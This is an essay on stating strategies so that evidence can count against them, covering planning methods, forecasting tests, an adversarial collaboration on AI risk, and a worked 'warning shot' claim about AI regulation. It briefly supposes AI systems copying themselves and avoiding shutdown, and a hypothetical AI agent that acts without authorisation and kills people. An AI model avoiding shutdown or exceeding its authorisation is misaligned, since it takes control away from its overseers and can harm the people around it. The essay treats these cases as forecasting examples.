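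The answer would be informative if both sides accepted it. The market puts the chance of a yes at 7 per cent, while a believer would have said 50. A yes would therefore multiply the odds on the believer's view, against the market's, by about seven, and a no would roughly halve them. For the answer to be that informative, the market's owner would need to compare what a large sample of researchers said about the risk before July 2026 with what the same people say afterwards.

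## Stating a strategy so that evidence can count against it

The market's question about AI researchers can settle an argument only if both sides accept its terms before they know the answer. Planners, intelligence analysts and psychologists have developed several ways to get people to commit in advance. The evidence that these methods work is limited, but each one removes a particular kind of excuse.

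### Assumption-Based Planning

At the end of the Cold War the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead, and the research institute RAND devised a method for it. The method starts from an existing plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. Planners list the plan's important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change in the plan if they were false.
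2. They pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could make false within the planning period.
3. For each of these they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. They choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true (or to make it false, if they would prefer that).
5. They choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

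Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing" for assumptions that a plan rests on.

The first step is hard because people rarely write their assumptions down. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to ask, for each thing the organisation intends to do, what would have to be true of the world for it to be the right choice. They did this with a draft of the Army's future doctrine and agreed with the officers who had written it on 23 assumptions, eight of which the draft had left unstated. One important assumption was that American long-range weapons would work against future enemies. The Army also expected to fight alongside allies, but this was not an important assumption because the Army would not have had to change its plans to fight alone.

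The embargo's planners could have treated their second assumption, that no other state would buy the neighbour's ore, in the same way. The signpost could be a foreign port unloading more than a tenth of the neighbour's former ore exports in any three months. As a shaping action, the government could offer the most likely buyer cheap ore from elsewhere. As a hedge, it could draft an inspection agreement to propose if the embargo leaked. After the missile launch, nobody could then blame a foreign buyer unless shipments had exceeded the signpost's threshold.

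Dewar and colleagues take their main business example from Peter Schwartz's account of planning at Royal Dutch/Shell. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas from the North Atlantic, assuming that prices would stay high. Its planners saw that prices could collapse if the Soviet Union reformed and European governments dropped an informal 35 per cent limit on the Soviet share of their gas market. They watched for the rise of particular reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Meanwhile, Shell cut the platform's cost and refused to pay high prices for oil fields. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half their price six months earlier.

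A single success picked out afterwards is weak evidence for a method. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that even following one plan for years would not prove it without a competing plan for comparison. They ask instead whether planners find the method useful. RAND has since applied the method to rival American counterterrorism strategies, according to beSpacific's *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, but that doesn't prove it works either.

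The method also has gaps. Many signposts are ambiguous. One of the Army's imagined futures had the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this was happening, so planners must decide beforehand how many would. Two assumptions may well fail together, but planners consider the failure of only one at a time, because four assumptions can fail in 15 combinations and ten in more than a thousand.

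The method's most serious gap is that planners may leave their core claim off the list. In the Army exercise, planners mainly wanted assumptions about things in the outside world that the Army could not control. Someone planning an embargo the same way would think of smugglers and foreign buyers, but might never write down "rulers give up weapons to get their trade back", and the method would then leave that claim untested.

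### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence company, describes it as listing and questioning the most important working assumptions behind an analysis. Analysts usually write down their current judgment, then everything that must be true for it to hold. They ask why they believe each assumption, what would undermine it, and whether the judgment would still hold without it.

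Trainers often illustrate the check with the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man who acted alone and drove a white van. Police eventually arrested two Black men in a blue car. A check would have shown how little evidence supported each assumption before those assumptions narrowed the search.

The check takes little effort, but its benefits are uncertain. Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American intelligence agencies do not systematically evaluate such techniques. In their small pilot review, the minority of reports that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others did. But according to the summary published by RAND, some of these reports did not make their key assumptions clear. The techniques may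 also not have caused the wider range, since more careful analysts might both choose them and think of more outcomes.

If analysts list their assumptions without writing down how likely each one is, nobody can apply the consistency check on stated probabilities after a failure.

### Conditional forecasts and severe tests

Adding a date and a probability turns a strategic theory into a conditional forecast, such as "if the government does X by this date, there is a 60 per cent chance of Y by that one". In their reply in Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock want forecasts to pass "the clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could say whether the forecast came true without asking what the forecaster meant. "The embargo will put pressure on the ruler" fails the test, while "The neighbour will launch no missile with a range above 300 kilometres in the third year" passes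 if someone can measure the range.

Many conditional forecasts are never scored because their conditions are not met. The economist Robin Hanson, in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*, answers that researchers can score the forecasts whose conditions came true, but that they will need many more forecasts to tell good forecasters from bad. To distinguish reliably between events that happen 70 per cent of the time and events that happen 60 per cent of the time, a researcher needs about 140 scored forecasts. If the condition holds in only one case in five, the researcher has to collect about 700.

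No government will run 700 embargoes, but it can make many forecasts about one, such as how it will affect fuel prices or the ruling group's income. The accuracy of these forecasts would at least show how far to trust the government's forecasters on the auxiliary hypotheses.

Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if it survived a check that would very probably have exposed it had it been false. Suppose the embargo's planners predict rising prices in a country where prices already rise by 30 per cent a year. The prediction will come true whether or not the embargo works, so its success is no evidence for the embargo. Predicting that imported fuel will double in price relative to home-grown food is a better test, because that prediction could well fail if the embargo does not work.

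People who disagree about how likely a theory is can still agree about how severe a test would be, which makes severity a useful standard in political disputes. But judging severity requires estimating what would happen if the theory were false. For an embargo, that means estimating what prices would have done without one, and the two sides may disagree about that as well.

### Adversarial collaboration

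In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. The largest attempt at one on AI risk is the study mentioned earlier, in which Tetlock and others asked sceptics what would change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics", nine of them forecasters with excellent records, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists in the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

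*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which sceptics and concerned participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The organisers also asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to something outside the project, the greater attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since OpenAI released GPT-4.

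Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain much of it either. The best shared crux was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 percentage points on average, from a starting gap of 22.7. The organisers note that this may be unavoidable, because people who agreed that one early result would settle the matter would already disagree less.

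The two sides also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants mostly chose questions about whether researchers could make AI systems do what people intend, while sceptics mostly chose questions about lethal technologies and displays of harmful, power-seeking behaviour. A test designed by one side would therefore often fail to persuade the other. The participants were few and not randomly chosen, so other groups might behave differently.

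The participants did not reach agreement, but they left a dated record of what each expected and what would change their minds, so it will be harder for them to reinterpret the results in 2030. The three concerned participants who were encouraged by policymakers' attention should also become more worried if that attention leads to nothing.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave complicated answers. None said that the results favoured the other side more than their own. Most rated the work as better than their usual research, and 27 said they would do it again. But all of them had finished or nearly finished a project, so the sample leaves out people whose collaborations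 collapsed. The scholars recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement made before the work starts.

A test that supporters of rival theories agree on can still miss a theory's core claim. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, explains that a theory may need extra auxiliary hypotheses before it predicts anything about an experiment chosen to suit its rivals. Its supporters then have little confidence in the prediction, so a failed prediction counts little against the theory. Researchers looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction may also end up with one that concerns only a side issue.

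### Rewriting the warning-shot claim

"A warning shot will galvanise governments" fails the clairvoyance test at almost every word. Here is a version that passes it, or nearly does:

*Suppose that between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 an AI agent takes actions that its operators did not authorise and, in one connected episode, kills at least ten people or does at least $1 billion of damage. There is then a 54 per cent chance that within 24 months the United States will enact a statute that lets officials stop any company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Without such an event, the chance in any 24 months is 10 per cent.*

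The wording rules out particular excuses. The warning shot is defined by its cause and harm, so "officials were alarmed" is a prediction, not part of the definition. The harm threshold is well above the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, so nobody can later say the event was too small. An event that caused more than, say, 100,000 deaths would count as a catastrophe instead of a warning. The claim concerns the United States because American companies built the agents behind the best-known incidents, and a believer who expects more from Britain or China should give separate numbers for them. The predicted action must be a statute covering every company, because otherwise the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic, which officials lifted within weeks, would count. The limit of twenty-four months is longer than Congress took to legislate after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

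The table breaks the claim into links that must hold once an event has happened. Each probability assumes that the earlier links held. The numbers are illustrative, and real believers and sceptics would supply their own.

| Link | How people would check it | Believer | Sceptic | What to blame if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials notice | Committees in both chambers hold hearings on the event within 60 days | 0.95 | 0.95 | The assumption that an event of this size gets attention |
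| They see it as a loss of control over AI | Most committee members name this as a main cause in an anonymous survey after six months | 0.90 | 0.50 | The assumption that people will recognise the cause |
| They expect worse | Most say in the same survey that a worse event is likely within five years without new rules | 0.80 | 0.40 | The assumption that people draw lessons about stronger systems |
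| A usable bill is ready | A bill containing the power to stop a model was before Congress on the day of the event | 0.90 | 0.90 | The campaigners' preparation |
| The bill becomes law | The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, within 24 months | 0.80 | 0.35 | The core claim, that alarmed governments act |

The believer's five numbers multiply to about 0.49. If the chain breaks, there is still a 10 per cent chance that a statute passes for some other reason, which brings the total to 0.54. The sceptic's numbers multiply to about 0.06, and the same allowance brings the total to 0.15. So the sceptic's claim, to the same standard, is this:

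*After the same kind of event, the chance of the same statute within the same 24 months is 15 per cent, against 10 per cent without an event. The chain will probably break when officials explain what happened, when they judge whether worse will follow, or when they have to restrain a powerful industry.*

The sceptic has to give up some excuses too. If Congress passes the statute after the first four links have held, its passage counts against the sceptic's core claim that even alarmed governments will not restrain a powerful industry. The sceptic cannot then dismiss the law as rushed or badly drafted, because the agreement specifies its contents. If the statute passes after an earlier link has failed, it counts much less against the sceptic, since both sides allowed for a law that had other causes.

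If Congress passed a statute, the odds on the believer's view against the sceptic's would rise by a factor of about 3.5, and if it did not, they would fall by nearly half. The survey could provide stronger evidence within six months. If it found that most committee members noticed the event but did not blame a loss of control over AI, the odds would shift by a factor of five towards the sceptic. After such a result, both sides would give a statute the same 10 per cent probability, so its absence two years later would not change the odds further. By Mayo's standard the hearings are not a test, because both sides are almost sure that Congress would hold them.

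Believers should also use each excuse only once. Suppose officials misread the cause of two separate events. After the first event, believers can reasonably blame the second assumption. After the second event, misreading looks like a normal result of such events, just as new buyers may be a normal result of embargoes, and believers should permanently lower that 0.90.

An arbiter would still have to decide whether the operators had authorised the agent's actions, which critics disputed after the July breach. Each side could name one expert, and those two could choose a third. They should settle beforehand whether a bill that fails by one vote counts for anything, since Tetlock's experts often claimed near misses. They also need to check today whether the fourth link holds. Bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so a bill like the FRONTIER Act will need a sponsor to reintroduce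 it.

Writing the claim down also separates it from the strategy of relying on it, since someone could be right that warning shots work and still be wrong to wait for one. A believer may give a qualifying event only a 30 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028, which makes the chance that an event happens and leads to a statute through this chain about 15 per cent.

### Why strictness can be a mistake

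Anyone who abandons every strategy at its first failure will abandon some good ones. The losses over Schweinfurt in October 1943 were a fair reason to give up daylight bombing, but fighter escorts solved the problem within months. Giving up also wastes earlier work, such as training customs officers or spending years negotiating an alliance, and allies may be slow to join the next effort.

Opponents can exploit a public failure condition. If a ruler knows that the embargo will end after two years if the missiles are still flying, he needs to hold out only until then. A company that opposes an AI law would need only to delay it past the 24th month and then announce that experience had refuted the campaigners. Dewar and colleagues see a related danger in signposts, which an enemy can fake, and in hedging, which may invite an attack. Someone facing a wild animal, for example, should stand firm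 and look fierce, because backing away to gain a head start may provoke it.

Measures can also become unreliable once people know they are being judged by them, because meeting a measure is easier than achieving the result it stands for. If a ministry judges its customs service by how many ships it searches, officers will search fishing boats to raise the total. If the measure is whether an agency has the required legal powers, Congress might pass the statute and give the agency no staff.

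The deepest objection comes from philosophers of science. Lakatos wanted people to treat young research programmes leniently, because they can take decades to produce confirmed predictions. Feyerabend defended a "principle of tenacity", which allows scientists to keep a promising theory despite serious difficulties. His favourite case was Copernicus, who argued in 1543 that the Earth moves round the sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody could detect the shift. Defenders said that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, which looked like an excuse. Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of one star in 1838.

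The Copernican case gives only limited support to a strategist who wants to persist. People remember Copernicus because he was right, and there is no list of the wrong theories that people defended for centuries. Astronomers who kept an unproven theory also harmed almost nobody, whereas an embargo harms the people of the target country for as long as a government persists with it. Feyerabend paired tenacity with a demand for many competing theories, because evidence against a theory often becomes visible only when someone develops an alternative. A ministry that wants to follow him should pay a few people to work on the rival policy while it persists with its own.

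### A stopping rule that allows for patience

A stopping rule is a decision made in advance about what result would lead people to reduce or end a strategy. It can allow for a missed milestone and still end most unsound strategies. Suppose that a sound strategy meets each yearly milestone with a probability of 60 per cent and an unsound one with a probability of 20 per cent. If a government stops at the first miss, it will drop 78 per cent of sound strategies and 99 per cent of unsound ones within three years. If it waits for a second miss, it will drop only 35 per cent of sound strategies but still 90 per cent of unsound ones.

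How long a government waits for a strategy to work should depend on how quickly its mechanism could produce results and on whether stopping too early or too late would do more harm. A government should be quick to end an embargo that impoverishes a whole population, but it can take longer to end a research project with five staff.

A ministry can keep the rule private by depositing its conditions with an auditor or a parliamentary committee and publishing them when the policy ends. The ruler then cannot plan around the date, and the auditor or committee would notice if the minister moved it. To make gaming harder, the auditor can supplement the number of ships searched with a measure the ministry does not control, such as the price of fuel in the neighbour's shops.

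Supporters who want more time should have to make a new prediction that other people can check soon. Someone who argues that the embargo needs a third year because of smuggling could predict that fuel prices will rise within four months of closing the passes. If prices do not rise, the extension ends early. This rule leaves room for a struggling theory to recover, a possibility Lakatos and Feyerabend cared about, but it requires some sign of recovery along the way.

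Campaigners who plan around warning shots could adopt the following rule:

1. They reach no verdict until 24 months after a qualifying event, unless an earlier link in the chain fails first.
2. After one event without a statute, they halve what they spend on preparing for incidents and put the rest into persuading officials directly.
3. After a second, they stop, unless they have repaired the link that broke the first time and the evidence shows that it held.
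4. If no qualifying event happens by the end of 2028, they review the strategy anyway, because preparations for an event that never comes also cost money.
5. They start again if another country passes such a statute after a similar event.

Someone who began by thinking the believer and the sceptic equally likely to be right would give the believer a 35 per cent chance of being right after one event without a statute, and 23 per cent after two. Neither figure is low enough to rule out the believer's view, and a few people might sensibly go on studying the idea. But at 23 per cent, a campaign with limited money should probably spend it on something else.
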